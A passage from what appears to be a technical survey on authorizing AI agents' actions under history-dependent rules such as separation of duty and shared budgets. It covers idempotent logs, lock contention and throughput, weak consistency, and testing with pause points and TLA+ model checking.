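A log is flexible because a rule can select past events in ways that nobody planned when the system stored them. Gama and colleagues build their histories from such a log. It works as a history because the policy engine writes to it before replying, which in effect makes the authorizer its owner. Deleting old events takes care, though. Once someone has approved a payment, the rule against approving one's own request no longer needs the request and approval events, but a 30-day spending limit still needs the approval. Gama and colleagues' system detects such conflicts when an administrator installs the rules, and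 blocks the deletion until the administrator resolves them.

For Dana's company, the authorizer is the best owner because the two duties take effect in different systems, the supplier register and the bank, and neither system handles both. If both duties changed the same database, the application would be the better choice.

### Crashes and repeated requests

| When the crash happens | What the database holds | What the same request gets on a second try |
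| :- | :- | :- |
| Before the commit | Nothing | A new decision |
| After the commit, before the reply | The decision and any history entry | The original decision |
| After the reply | The decision and any history entry | The original decision, with the reservation's current state |

In the first two cases the caller can't tell which has happened, so the authorizer has to recognise a repeated request. Decat describes a coordinator that adds a film to a viewer's count and crashes before replying. The viewer loses one of ten films without having watched it, and a retry would use up another. Decat proposes caching the decision and returning it on a retry without updating the count again. A crash would erase a cache held in the server's memory, so the decision should be stored in the database.

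In step 2 of the transaction, the authorizer looks for the request's identifier in the log. If `r-80` is already there with the same hash, the authorizer returns the stored decision and adds nothing. If the hash differs, it rejects the request, as Beshane's prototype also does. Without this check, an agent could get a permit for 100 euros and reuse its identifier for 10,000. When two identical copies arrive together, the second waits for the lock and then gets the first one's decision. An altered copy that names another supplier takes a different lock, so it and the original may both pass step 2, but the primary key on `request_id` makes the second insert fail.

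The identifier has to be marked as used in the same transaction that records the decision. Shaw's authorizer marks it in a separate transaction afterwards, and releases it after any error. In one test, the database committed a permit just before it crashed, and the authorizer reported a failure because it never received the confirmation. From reading the code, Shaw concludes that a retry would have produced a second record. Marking the identifier in the main transaction prevents this, but adds one more statement under the lock.

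Apart from this, the design worked well in testing. Shaw ran it 70 times, including 65 runs with faults such as a killed database, a broken network connection or a full disk. Callers received 125,112 decisions, all of which were in the log, and no request had two records. Shaw stopped individual programs on one laptop and did not test a power failure.

A stored permit records a past decision that may no longer be valid. If the bank rejected Dana's payment and the system released the reservation, the old permit must not authorize another attempt. The authorizer should return the permit with the reservation's state, and a new attempt needs a new identifier. The reservation and the outbox described earlier handle what happens after the reply.

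If the application generates a random identifier for every tool call, it will not recognise a payment that the model requests twice. Fatmi's authorizer instead uses a hash of the action. In a test with a million copies of one request and 64 workers, all the copies got the same decision and the action never ran twice. With a hash, though, two invoices from V for the same amount could look like one payment unless the action includes the invoice number. An identifier built from the invoice number and an attempt number avoids both problems, provided the application rather than the model assigns the attempt number.

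A slow reply can also leave a permit in the log for a call that was never sent. In Shaw's tests, 4,548 decisions (3.6%) arrived after the client software's two-second timeout. An enforcement point that refuses calls when it gets no answer would have given up by then, but the log would still hold a permit. In Dana's case, the reserved payment would never be sent but would still block the change to V's details. Shaw suggests sending the deadline with the request, so that the authorizer can refuse if it hasn't committed in time. The enforcement point can also report that it never sent the call, so that the system can release the reservation.

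### Lagging replicas and freshness tokens

If step 3 reads from a replica, a copy of the database that may lag some seconds behind, the authorizer may miss a payment committed two seconds earlier even while holding the lock from step 1. The whole transaction therefore has to run on the primary server, unless a coordinator supplies the recent updates from its cache.

Google's authorization system, Zanzibar, usually reads from replicas and uses tokens to limit how old the data can be. *Zanzibar*, by Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, who removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add new text. Zanzibar must not let Bob see that text by checking an outdated copy of the list. When Charlie saves the text, Zanzibar issues a token called a zookie, which contains a timestamp, and the application stores it with the new version. The application sends the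 zookie with later checks, and Zanzibar uses data at least as recent as that timestamp.

This guarantee doesn't prevent Dana's double permit. Suppose both calls carry a token for 09:00:00, and the authorizer reads the history for each at 09:00:01. Both reads are fresh enough and return nothing, so the authorizer permits both calls. The token doesn't stop another call from adding an entry after the read.

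Zanzibar has a separate mechanism for competing writes. A client reads all of an object's entries, including a lock entry, and then sends its changes. Zanzibar commits them only if the lock entry hasn't been modified since the read. This is another form of the version check described earlier. A builder who keeps the history in a system like Zanzibar would need one object with a lock entry for each conflict key.

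Fresh reads are also slower, because checks with a token less than ten seconds old often have to contact another region. Only about 1% of Google's checks use a token this recent, but an orchestrator makes calls so close together that most of its history checks would probably need data this fresh.

### One order for everything, or one for each key

The transaction above numbers the decisions separately for each conflict key. Many audit logs instead put all records in one hash chain, where each record's hash covers the record and the hash before it:

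hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th record and ‖ joins the two inputs. Changing an old record breaks every later link. But each hash depends on the previous one, so every decision has to wait for the one before it, even if the two concern different suppliers.

Beshane measured a prototype with one global sequence. It stored about 243 records a second, writing each one safely to disk, whether one, four or eight workers sent requests. Adding workers only made requests slower, with the median time rising from about 4 ms for one worker to 16 ms for four and 32 ms for eight. Splitting the log across several files did not help, because the records still shared one sequence. Shaw's authorizer keeps one chain per customer company. Sixteen writers wrote 77 records a second on a single chain and 215 on 16 separate chains.

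Dana's rule doesn't need a global order, because a payment to W cannot change the answer for V. Some rules involve more than one key. If the company also limits each person to changing three suppliers' bank details per cycle, calls about V and W can conflict, so each also needs the key "Dana, this cycle". The schema then needs another table to store a sequence number for each of a decision's keys. Because every call holds all its locks until it commits, two decisions appear in the same order under every key they share.

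An investigator may still want to know which of two unrelated decisions came first, but clocks on different servers can differ. Zanzibar spreads its log of changes randomly over many parts and orders the changes by timestamps from Google's Spanner database. Spanner guarantees that a later, dependent change gets a later timestamp, which few companies' databases do.

Committing decisions in order for each key and protecting them together afterwards makes more sense than keeping a hash chain for each key. A chain for each key would be weak protection against tampering, because most of Dana's keys have only one or two records per cycle, and someone who deletes all of a key's records leaves no broken link. Beshane's prototype combines batches of stored records into a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose top value changes if any record changes, and signs the result. This takes 97 ms for 100,000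 records and doesn't delay any decision. Records are unprotected until their batch is signed, so the company should sign often.

### What the log shows about decisions and effects

A committed row is good evidence of what the authorizer decided, which facts it used and which version of the policy it applied, but it doesn't show that the action happened. In Shaw's tests, the log held decisions for 287 requests that never got an answer.

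An intact hash chain doesn't show that the log is complete either. After the database lost seven decisions under asynchronous commit, every chain still passed verification, because the missing records were the newest and losing them left a shorter but valid chain. As Beshane points out, signatures don't show that the policy code ran correctly, and whoever holds the signing key can show different histories to different people. If an agent pays V by a route that avoids the authorizer, there is no record to check.

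The company can find many of these problems by comparing the log with records that the authorizer does not control. If the payment instruction includes the request identifier, the company can match the log against the bank's statement. It can also match the log against the replies that the enforcement point received, which is how Shaw found the seven lost decisions.

| What exists | What is missing | Possible explanation |
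| :- | :- | :- |
| A permit in the log | The payment on the bank's statement | Nobody sent it, the bank rejected it, or it is still in a queue |
| A payment on the bank's statement | A permit in the log | Someone bypassed the authorizer, or the log lost the record |
| A permit that the enforcement point received | The matching row in the log | The database lost a commit, or someone deleted the row |

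## Estimating and reducing the cost in throughput

Conflicting calls have to take turns, which limits how many of them the authorizer can decide. If each decision holds a conflict key for *s* seconds, that key can serve at most 1/*s* decisions a second, however many servers the company adds. When λ calls arrive per second, the load on the key, or the share of time that it is in use, is

ρ = λ × *s*

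If the calls arrive at random and every hold takes equally long, the average wait for the key is

*W* = ρ*s* / (2(1 − ρ))

Suppose 200 sub-agents draw on one team budget, and each makes a call every 4 seconds. The budget's key then receives 50 calls a second:

| Hold per decision | Most decisions per second | Load at 50 calls a second | Average wait |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 5 ms | 200 | 25% | 0.8 ms |
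| 10 ms | 100 | 50% | 5 ms |
| 15 ms | 67 | 75% | 23 ms |
| 19 ms | 53 | 95% | 180 ms |
| 40 ms | 25 | 200% | Keeps growing |
| 800 ms | 1.25 | 4,000% | Keeps growing |

In the last row, the system holds the key through an 800 ms tool call. Agents usually wait for an answer before they call again, so the queue would stop growing at 200 calls, but each sub-agent could make only one call every 160 seconds. The 40 ms authorizer from the earlier examples can handle the 2,000 decisions a day at Dana's company, but it is too slow for this budget.

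Bursts and occasional slow decisions can make waits much longer than those in the table. If an orchestrator starts all 200 sub-agents at once, the last call waits about a second even with a 5 ms hold. When holds vary, the average wait is λ × (average of *s*²) / (2(1 − ρ)), so long holds increase it disproportionately. If 1% of decisions take 500 ms and the rest take 5 ms, the average wait rises from 0.8 to 126 ms.

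An optimistic check has a similar limit. A permit can commit only if the authorizer read the key's version after the previous permit committed, so permits under the same key commit at least one read-to-commit time apart. Denials don't count towards this limit because they leave the version unchanged.

### Why a fast check can still be a bottleneck

Research on agents often compares the time for a check with the time for model inference. *Securing the Agent* (2026) reports that access checks added about 19 ms to a document search, while inference through a commercial API took 3 to 7 seconds. In the audited agent system described in *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), in-memory checks took at most 0.008% of a round's total time.

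These comparisons are fair for the delay to a single call, but they don't show how many calls a shared key can handle. Two hundred models can reason at the same time, but their calls to one key go through one by one. A read-only search needs no such key, but if a history-dependent rule held one for 19 ms per call, 50 calls a second would bring it to 95% load. *Persona-Execution Separation* also sent 50 calls at once without slowing them down, but each call went through a separate instance, so the test didn't measure contention for a shared ledger.

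A builder can estimate how long a key is held by adding up the times of the storage operations inside the protected step. *Persona-Execution Separation* tested a product in which writing an audit record took a median of 6.3 ms to a database and about 0.05 ms in memory. A key held only for the database write could serve about 158 decisions a second. Beshane's log stored about 243 records a second at roughly 4 ms each, which also fits the 1/*s* limit.

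Needless refusals slow an agent down far more than short waits do. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine that remembers an agent's earlier actions, takes less than 1 ms to check an action. But when it blocks one, the model has to propose another, and this added 4.4 to 10.7 seconds on average, depending on the model and benchmark. If the authorizer can resolve a conflict by waiting 20 ms or deciding again, it should do so before it returns anything to the model.

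### Measurements of Decat's coordinator and FACADE

Decat tested the coordinator on virtual machines with two to eight processors, in work published in 2015 and 2016. With the client, coordinator and worker on one machine, coordination added 0.98 ms to a request. With separate machines and several coordinators, the added time rose towards about 14 ms, levelling off because a request never involves more than two coordinators. With *n* coordinators, the chance that the same one manages both the subject and the resource is 1/*n*, so with ten coordinators, 90% of requests already need two.

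Decat measured throughput with a policy from a patient-monitoring service, which had 14 rules and 27 attributes. A single machine handled about 800 requests a second with two processors, 1,500 with four and 2,000 with eight. A central coordinator with up to ten worker machines reached about 2,800 a second on two processors and 4,600 on four. Distributed coordinators handled 898 requests a second on one machine and 1,232 on two. Doubling the hardware raised throughput by only 37% because part of the capacity went into messages between the coordinators. Throughput was still rising at ten machines.

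None of these scaling tests included conflicts. In a separate test, Decat gave requests an artificial chance of conflict, and throughput fell steadily until it reached zero at 100%. In a simple model that explains this decline, each attempt fails with probability *c*, so a request needs 1/(1 − *c*) attempts on average and useful capacity shrinks to 1 − *c* of the maximum. At 90% conflicts, the system makes ten attempts per decision and keeps a tenth of its capacity. Conflicts would be frequent with 200 sub-agents sharing one budget.

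Bui and colleagues compared FACADE with Decat's protocol in 2017. They wrote both in a language based on Python and ran them on three desktop PCs. Each test sent 5,000 random requests and simulated a system with ten coordinators. 10% of the requests updated the history, except where the table gives another share.

| Test | FACADE | Decat's protocol |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Average response time, one client | 37.7 ms | 91.1 ms |
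| Network messages per request | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Peak throughput, 1,000 objects | 344 requests/s | 318 requests/s |
| Throughput, 200 objects | 295 requests/s | 305 requests/s |
| Peak throughput, no updates | 412 requests/s | 373 requests/s |
| Peak throughput, 20% updates | 303 requests/s | 283 requests/s |

FACADE answered a lone client in less than half the time Decat's protocol took, but its peak throughput was only 8% higher. With fewer objects, more requests conflicted and Decat's protocol did slightly better. Some of FACADE's speed came from caching data that the workers had read, which saved database queries. The throughput differences are too small to decide between the two, but FACADE seems the better choice when quick answers matter and conflicts are rare.

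### Measurements from 2026

Fernandez tested how slow storage affects the Agent Control Protocol. The test ran ten workers on a laptop processor and added an artificial delay to each of the four storage calls that a decision makes:

| Delay per storage call | Delay per decision | Requests per second |
| :- | :- | :- |
| None, data in memory | About 0 | 920,000 |
| 0.25 ms | 1 ms | 4,100 |
| 1 ms | 4 ms | 1,600 |
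| 5 ms | 20 ms | 470 |

Evaluating the rules took less than a microsecond throughout, so storage caused almost the whole drop. The test doesn't measure how much throughput falls when conflicting decisions have to take turns. Ten workers that each need 20 ms per request can finish 500 requests a second if they all wait at the same time, which is close to the measured 470. Taking turns would have limited them to 50. For the team budget with 200 sub-agents, a 20 ms hold would therefore mean 100% load and an ever-growing queue.

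He and Yu measured their commit protocol on a 16-core server with PostgreSQL and fast solid-state storage. It added 3.22 ms to a commit on average, and 8.41 ms or more in the slowest 1% of cases. Taking locks accounted for 1.14 ms and checking signed grants for 1.18 ms. Verifying the sealed order and storing a receipt took the rest.

With no outside changes, both versions of the protocol peaked with 32 workers, the weaker one at 1,842 transactions a second and the strict one at 1,418. PostgreSQL's Serializable setting without the protocol peaked at 1,120 with 16 workers and fell to 310 with 128, because the database kept aborting transactions. That drop is a reason to test Serializable with as many workers as the company expects to run, but these results come from a single workload and don't show that locks are always faster.

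### Why these figures do not give a ranking

| | Hardware | What one operation includes | Highest rate reported |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Decat | Virtual machines | A policy decision with conflict checks | About 4,600/s |
| Bui and colleagues | Three desktop PCs | A policy decision with conflict checks, in a slower language | 412/s |
| Fernandez | One laptop processor | A risk score from data in memory, in a separate test of the evaluation alone | About 1,720,000/s |
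| He and Yu | 16-core server | A database change with locks, signed grants and a receipt | 1,842/s |

The operations in the last column differ so much that the rates are little help in judging which design is better. Even the same protocol can produce very different results in two tests. Decat's protocol added at most 14 ms in the original tests, while requests took 91.1 ms in Bui and colleagues' version, a time that includes policy evaluation and database queries. Their comparison of FACADE and Decat's protocol is the only one here that tests two of these designs on the same machines with the same requests.

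Each test also either spread requests over many objects or didn't report how many calls shared a key. A company with one busy budget therefore has to measure its own hold time and apply the 1/*s* limit.

### Spreading the load over more keys

Splitting a key helps if the calls that share it don't need to conflict. Suppose the 200 sub-agents are paying 20 suppliers for Dana, and the company uses Dana alone as the key for the supplier rule. If the calls are spread evenly, adding the supplier and the cycle to the key cuts the traffic from 50 calls a second on one key to 2.5 on each of 20 keys. With a 5 ms hold, the load on each key falls from 25% to 1.25%. If half the calls concern one supplier, that supplier's key still has a load of 12.5%, so the busiest key matters more than the average.

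A narrower key must still cover all the actions the rule depends on. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that atomic reservations keep a task within its budget however many sub-agents it starts, but the proof applies to one task at a time. A limit on Dana's total spending therefore needs a budget that all of Dana's tasks share.

For separation of duty, a busy key may reduce throughput very little after the first permit. Once a payment by Dana to V is confirmed, later payments don't change which duty Dana has for V in that cycle, so the authorizer can read that duty from a local copy and permit more payments without taking the lock. This doesn't work if the decision log numbers every decision under the key, as in the schema described earlier, because each call then has to update the same row.

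This doesn't help with a limit on a total, since every payment changes the total. The company can divide the limit into ten shares, so each share's key receives 5 calls a second instead of 50, but small shares can block useful work. In an experiment in *Token Budgets* (2026), three child agents shared a budget of 60 units and each used 23. Without a lock they exceeded the budget in all 30 runs, and with a lock and reservations they never did. When the system gave each agent a third of the budget, none could start, because each had 20 units but was estimated to need 31. Raising the total so that each agent had 33 let all three finish.

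If the limit can't be divided, the authorizer can process waiting calls in batches. It takes the lock once, decides the calls in order, counting each permitted call before deciding the next, and stores all the results in one transaction. Suppose the authorizer holds the lock for 5 ms per call, 1 ms to decide and 4 ms to commit. A batch of ten then takes 14 ms instead of 50, which raises the maximum throughput from 200 to about 714 decisions a second. The authorizer must not release any of the calls until the whole batch has committed.

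*TXSQL* (2025) describes a database that uses a special locking method for groups of updates to busy rows. It treats a row as busy when more than about 32 transactions are waiting for it, and a background process returns the row to ordinary locking when the queue has cleared. A company could also use queue length to find keys that need batching, though if each request holds the lock for 5 ms, a queue of 32 already means a wait of 160 ms.

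### Skipping coordination where the rule allows it

Some rules can be enforced without making agents take turns. *Global Coherence* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, uses a test from database research to identify them. Two agents start from a valid state, each makes a change that is valid on its own, and the changes are combined. If the result can break the rule, checking each change independently cannot enforce the rule.

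- **Fixed roles:** reading a role changes nothing, so any number of checks can run at once.
- **A required earlier action:** if a payment needs a completed review and nobody can withdraw a review, new history entries never make a permit wrong. The authorizer can use a copy that lags behind. At worst it refuses a payment whose review has just finished, so it should look at the main record before refusing.
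- **Separation of duty and shared budgets:** both fail the test. With 10 units left, for example, two agents may each validly spend 6, which makes 12 together.

If a rule requires the authorizer to handle calls one at a time when it permits them, it may not require this when it denies them. For example, if a lagging copy of the record already shows a confirmed payment to V, the authorizer can refuse to let Dana change V's details without taking the lock, because the payment entry will stay in the record for the rest of the cycle. Only calls that still look allowed have to be checked against the main record.

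Even "fixed" data changes occasionally, as when someone loses a role. The company has to decide how old a local copy may be, since a copy that lags by ten seconds can allow access for ten seconds after the role is removed.

### Shortening the hold

The protected step should contain only the work that depends on the history. In *Securing the Agent*, 14 of the 19 ms were spent contacting an authentication server, about 5 ms looking up data and less than 1 ms evaluating the policy. An authorizer with similar timings could verify Dana's identity before taking the lock. It would then hold the lock for only about 5 ms, which would raise the limit from about 53 to 200 decisions a second. Model checks and human approvals should also happen before the authorizer takes the lock.

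Making fewer trips to storage also increases throughput. When Fernandez stored the protocol's data in Redis, a separate in-memory database, each request needed seven or eight round trips and the system handled about 2,300 requests a second. Grouping them into one trip for the reads and one for the writes raised this to 4,200. The reads and writes are still separate steps, though, so a rule like Dana's would need a lock or a version check around them.

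The hold can also grow as the history gets longer. In another of Fernandez's tests, ten workers handled about 79,800 requests a second for 100 agents but 11,800 for a single agent, largely because the software searched that agent's whole history on each request. A database index or a running total avoids searching the whole history.

### What weak consistency saves and what it allows

Some companies keep copies of their data in several regions and let each copy accept changes without first contacting the others. *ACGreGate* (Weber and Bieniusa, 2018) provides access control for databases that work this way. It stores permissions with the data and relies on two guarantees. First, every copy applies a permission change before any later data change that the new permissions should protect. Second, if two administrators set one user's permissions on the same object at the same time, the user keeps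 only the permissions that both granted.

This design is sound for rules about who may see or edit an object. A user who loses access to an album cannot see photos added afterwards, even on a distant copy, and the service can keep working while the network between regions is down. An authorizer that requires a single up-to-date record has to wait or refuse calls when it can't reach that record.

Weber and Bieniusa tested the system with two years of a university's student records, on a server with two Xeon processors. It handled 1,079 operations a second, compared with about 1,750 without access control. A separate central access control server handled 1,258 when the network added no delay, 76 with a 10 ms round trip, and 8 with 100 ms. They conclude that a central server is impractical over such distances.

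That conclusion is too broad for agents. With the 10 ms round trip, each request to the server took 13.9 ms, so a program that waits for every answer could complete about 72 requests a second, close to the measured 76. The limit in the test therefore seems to have been one program's waiting time rather than the server's capacity. Many agents could use the server at the same time, and 14 ms would barely slow an agent that makes a call every 4 seconds.

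Weak consistency allows violations of history-dependent rules. Weber and Bieniusa give the example of a consultant, Charly, who must not be responsible for two companies. One administrator appoints Charly for company A on one server while another appoints Charly for company B on a second server, before the servers have synchronized. Keeping only the permissions that both administrators granted doesn't help if the two appointments are stored as separate objects. If they are stored as one value, merging the copies may leave Charly with neither company, but Charly could already have read files from both.

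Weber and Bieniusa don't claim to support such rules. They note that decisions that depend on earlier ones need a single order of operations, and they consider FACADE's 37 ms too slow for their purposes. That figure reflects the use of Python on old desktop PCs more than the time needed for ordering, since much of it was local processing.

If the two calls reach different copies and the copies lag by one second, the formula from the earlier timeline gives a chance of about 7 in 100,000 that two calls made at random moments in an eight-hour day will both be permitted. A company with 1,000 such pairs a day would expect one double permit about every 14 working days. Under the same conditions, if an orchestrator makes both calls within 200 ms of each other, both will always pass. A weakly consistent design that produced few violations with human users could therefore fail routinely with agents.

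Some systems accept violations and repair them when the copies merge. SyncFree's *Protocols for invariant preservation and security* (2016), a report from a European research project on weakly consistent systems, describes work on such repairs. They suit data that the system fully controls, such as two bookings for a room that nobody has used yet, but they come too late for a payment or a disclosed file. For numeric limits, SyncFree instead proposes reservations and counters that give each copy a share in advance, which brings back some of the coordination the project aims to avoid.

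### Choosing a method

In the table below, contention is low if a key's load stays below about half and bursts clear quickly enough for the waiting agents.

| Type of rule | Low contention on a key | High contention on a key |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Fixed roles or attributes | Local copy with a maximum age | The same |
| A required earlier action that nobody can undo | Local copy; check the main record before refusing | The same |
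| Two conflicting duties, or a Chinese Wall | Uniqueness constraint | The same, with repeat permits and denials from a local copy once the first duty is confirmed |
| Total per calendar period | Conditional update of one row | Divided quotas, or batches if the limit can't be divided |
| Rolling total, such as 30 days | Version check or Serializable, with retries | Short lock with an indexed history, then batches |
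| Several keys in one call | One transaction, with retries | Locks in sorted order |
| Any of these with a slow action | Short decision step and a reservation | The same; never hold the lock during the action |
| A rule whose violations can be fully repaired | Any of the above | Weakly consistent copies with repair |

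## Testing that no interleaving breaks the rule

An authorizer can pass every ordinary test and still permit both of Dana's calls, because the faulty order of steps may never occur during testing. *ACIDRain* (Warszawski and Bailis, 2017) points out that low transaction volumes hide many such errors in normal operation.

Heavier traffic often fails to expose the race. Suppose a load test sends an unprotected authorizer 50 calls a second for ten minutes. Each call picks one of 100 employees and one of 500 suppliers at random, and is equally likely to be a payment or a change of bank details. With a check-to-record gap of 40 ms, about 60,000 pairs of calls overlap. But only one pair in 50,000 involves the same employee and supplier, and only half of those combine a payment with a change of bank details. Some of these employees will already have done one of the duties for that supplier, so only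 about one test run in three produces a double permit. Even then the tester may not notice, because load tests usually measure errors and response times, and a double permit looks like two successful calls.

### Pausing both calls after the history read

A pause-point test forces the timing that could break the rule. It pauses each of two calls just after the authorizer has read the history, and lets them continue once both have reached that point.

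```
test change_and_payment_overlap():
    gate = barrier(parties = 2, timeout = 2 seconds)

    after_history_read = function(call, attempt):
        if attempt == 1:
            gate.wait()        # after the timeout, carry on alone

    a = start(handle, change_details("Dana", "V"), as = "sub-agent 1")
    b = start(handle, pay("Dana", "V"),            as = "sub-agent 2")

    assert sorted(results(a, b)) == [DENY, PERMIT]
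    assert number_of_history_entries("Dana", "V") == 1
```

| Authorizer | What happens at the pause | Result |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Unprotected | Both calls arrive with an empty history | Two permits, so the test fails |
| Lock or uniqueness constraint | One call arrives while the other waits in the database | One permit, one denial |
| Version check or Serializable | Both arrive; one fails at the commit and decides again | One permit, one denial |

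The timeout is necessary because a correct lock keeps the second call from reaching the pause, so the first call would otherwise wait forever. The pause applies only to the first attempt so that a retry can finish.

The builder should run the test on the unprotected code first. If the test passes there, it isn't reaching the gap, perhaps because both calls share one database connection. The two calls also need to use different sub-agents' credentials, or the test won't detect a conflict key that wrongly includes the agent's identity. Two more tests check that the protection doesn't block too much. Two simultaneous payments to V should both succeed, and so should a change to V's details made at the same time as a payment to W.

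### Counting the possible orders

The pause-point test covers one interleaving, meaning one way in which the steps of two calls can mix. For a small case, a builder can count them all. Each call has three steps (read, decide, record) that must stay in order, so the number of interleavings is the number of ways to choose three of six positions for the first call:

6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

The authorizer denies a call only if it reads the history after the other call has recorded its entry. So one call must finish all three steps before the other starts, which happens in two of the 20 interleavings. In the other 18, the authorizer permits both calls. If each call is a single atomic step, only those two orders remain, and neither breaks the rule.

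Although 18 of the 20 interleavings permit both calls, this does not mean that 90% of real pairs go wrong, because real calls may arrive hours apart. The fraction also depends on how finely the builder divides the steps. If the builder merges "decide" with "read", the same system has six interleavings, four of which permit both calls.

The counts grow quickly. Three calls of three steps have 1,680 interleavings and four have 369,600, before anyone adds crashes or retries.

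### Writing the rule for a model checker

A model checker does this enumeration automatically. TLA+ is a language for describing a system as states and the steps between them. Its checker, TLC, explores every reachable state of a small version of the system and looks for one that breaks an invariant, a condition that must always hold. This model describes Dana's rule with the repaired authorizer:

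```
---- MODULE SupplierRule ----
VARIABLES pc, history, sent, done

Calls == {"change", "pay"}
Other(c) == IF c = "change" THEN "pay" ELSE "change"

Init == /\ pc = [c \in Calls |-> "new"]
        /\ history = {} /\ sent = {} /\ done = {}

Authorize(c) ==              \* read, decide and record in one step
    /\ pc[c] = "new"
    /\ IF Other(c) \in history
         THEN /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![c] = "denied"]
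              /\ UNCHANGED history
         ELSE /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![c] = "permitted"]
              /\ history' = history \cup {c}
    /\ UNCHANGED <<sent, done>>

Send(c) == /\ pc[c] = "permitted"
           /\ sent' = sent \cup {c}
           /\ UNCHANGED <<pc, history, done>>

TakeEffect(c) ==             \* can happen at any later time
    /\ c \in sent
    /\ done' = done \cup {c}
    /\ UNCHANGED <<pc, history, sent>>

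CrashAndRetry(c) ==          \* the caller starts again
    /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![c] = "new"]
    /\ UNCHANGED <<history, sent, done>>

Expire(c) ==                 \* a timer removes the reservation
    /\ c \in history \ done
    /\ history' = history \ {c}
    /\ UNCHANGED <<pc, sent, done>>

Next == \E c \in Calls :
    \/ Authorize(c) \/ Send(c) \/ TakeEffect(c)
    \/ CrashAndRetry(c) \/ Expire(c)

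Rule == ~(Calls \subseteq done)
====
```

`Rule` is the condition that the two actions never both take effect. It refers to `done` rather than `history` because an expired reservation disappears from `history` while the payment can still go through.

Without `Expire`, the model has 25 reachable states, and none breaks the rule. Adding `Expire` makes violations possible. The shortest takes seven steps and is the failure described earlier, in which a timer releases the reservation before the bank makes the payment. Letting only unsent calls expire does not fix this, because a call can keep its permit after its reservation is released and be sent later, so the step that releases the reservation also has to cancel the permit.

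The builder models the unprotected authorizer by splitting `Authorize` into three actions and storing what each call read. A second invariant can require that the two calls are never both denied. Because `done` is a set, it can't record that a retry paid V twice. Checking for that requires a counter.

When TLC finds a violation, it reports the steps that led to it. *AgentRFC* (2026), which tests protocols for agents, exports these steps and replays them against a running implementation. It checks its 11 invariants in separate runs, because a combined run would stop at the first violation and leave any others unreported. Dana's company can turn each reported sequence into a new pause-point test.

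Small models can reveal many failures. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) produced four kinds of concurrency failure with only two agents and at most four operations. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) limits its models to 12 operations, partly because recent incidents depended on a single exposed tool or endpoint rather than on large deployments.

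A result for two calls doesn't prove that the rule holds for any number of calls. That takes a mathematical proof. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) describes an environment in which coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code write such proofs. The agents use TLC for quick feedback, and a separate proof checker establishes the final result. Even a proof covers only what it models. Khan proved properties of both a model and running code, but the proofs still assume that the programming language's lock works correctly.

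### Crash points to test

Real crashes need their own tests, because a model may place a step on the wrong side of a database commit. Zhu and Wang list the points at which a crash or lost message can do harm. For Dana's payment, the main ones are:

| Where the crash happens | Correct state afterwards | Typical mistake |
| :- | :- | :- |
| After storing the reservation, before marking it for sending | Reserved, then released | The reservation stays forever |
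| After marking it, before sending | Unknown until the bank gives proof | The system releases it and allows a conflicting call |
| After the bank pays, before its reply | Unknown, then confirmed | A timer releases it |
| After the reply arrives, before storing it | Confirmed once, even if the reply comes again | The system charges the budget twice |

In the crash tests described earlier, Zhu and Wang checked the stored data after every saved step, not only after recovery, because a violation can occur and disappear before the test ends. Their checker shares no code with the protocol, so a bug in the protocol's logic can't also make the checker miss a violation.

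One of the paper's models gives each budget unit exactly one location, so it cannot represent a unit with two owners. The paper therefore treats this model's check that the totals add up as a test for accounting slips, not as independent evidence that ownership is exclusive. A second model can represent double ownership, and a deliberately faulty version of it produced units with two owners.

### What Agent Control Protocol's model checked

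Fernandez ran TLC on the Agent Control Protocol with two agents at three sizes:

| Most ledger entries | Distinct states | Time | How the run ended |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 5 | 1,650,024 | 1 h 8 min | Completed |
| 6 | 27,648,560 | 4 h 13 min | Completed the safety checks, then ran out of memory |
| 11 | 4,294,930,695 | 10.5 h | Stopped when the disk was full |

TLC found no violation of the safety invariants in any run. It checked nine invariants in the smallest run and 11 in the others. The largest run was not exhaustive, so its result covers only the states that TLC reached. The invariants require, for example, that an agent in a cooldown (a temporary block after repeated denials) is always denied, and that the same request with the same count always gets the same risk score.

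These results provide no evidence about Dana's rule. The two agents write to one ledger, but as in Experiment 13, each decision uses only the requesting agent's history. Fernandez presents this isolation as a verified property, but separation of duty requires one sub-agent's action to affect the other's decision. The model also evaluates and records each request in a single step, so the race cannot occur in it. Fernandez's model of split systems, described earlier, has the intermediate state that this one lacks. Checking Dana's rule would require a history for each person and separate steps for reading and recording.

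In the run with six entries, TLC also reported a violation of a property about what must eventually happen, but it ran out of memory before it could show the steps that led to it. Fernandez attributes the violation to the small ledger, which two agents can fill before either makes the four requests that trigger a refusal. This is plausible, but the largest run ended without confirming it or ruling it out.

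A builder can make the same mistake with usage limits. If a model of the ten-film rule has room for only five history entries, it never reaches the limit, and the check passes without testing the rule. Reducing the limit to two films in the model avoids this and keeps the number of states small.

### The 28 histories in "When AI Agents Commit"

He and Yu tested their commit protocol with 28 scripted histories, each with a deliberate fault or disturbance:

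- Seven change something the agent relied on, such as a certificate, a policy or its authority.
- Eight test tampering and recovery. In one, a reply gets lost and the caller retries. In another, the program reads protected data before it has taken all its locks.
- Thirteen concern grants and required checks, such as reusing a grant for another order or taking outside locks in opposite orders.

Each history ran 100 times with random timing on four systems: the strict and weaker versions of the protocol, PostgreSQL's Serializable setting alone, and a gate that checked only declared database facts. Overall, Serializable alone allowed 41.2% of the anomalies and the gate allowed 18.5%. Both versions of the protocol produced the specified result in all 28 histories.

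One of the expected results was wrong, however. In the history with the miscalculated limit, described earlier, the weaker version accepted the invalid order in all 100 runs, and the suite counted each run as a success because it matched the expected result. More runs could not have revealed the error.

The published results for the two control systems cover only the first seven histories, so a reader can't tell whether an unprotected system would have failed on the other 21. Some of those 21, though, test features that only this protocol has. Random timing is also an unreliable way to find races. When a database value changed after the agent had read it, Serializable isolation alone accepted the outdated write in 48.3% of runs, so a single run would have missed the problem about half the time. A hundred independent runs without a failure would show only that the true failure rate is below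 about 3%, at 95% confidence.

He and Yu call the suite evidence of conformance, not proof. None of the 28 histories tests two calls that the rule allows separately but not together, so Dana's company would have to add that case.

### Tools that look for races in existing applications
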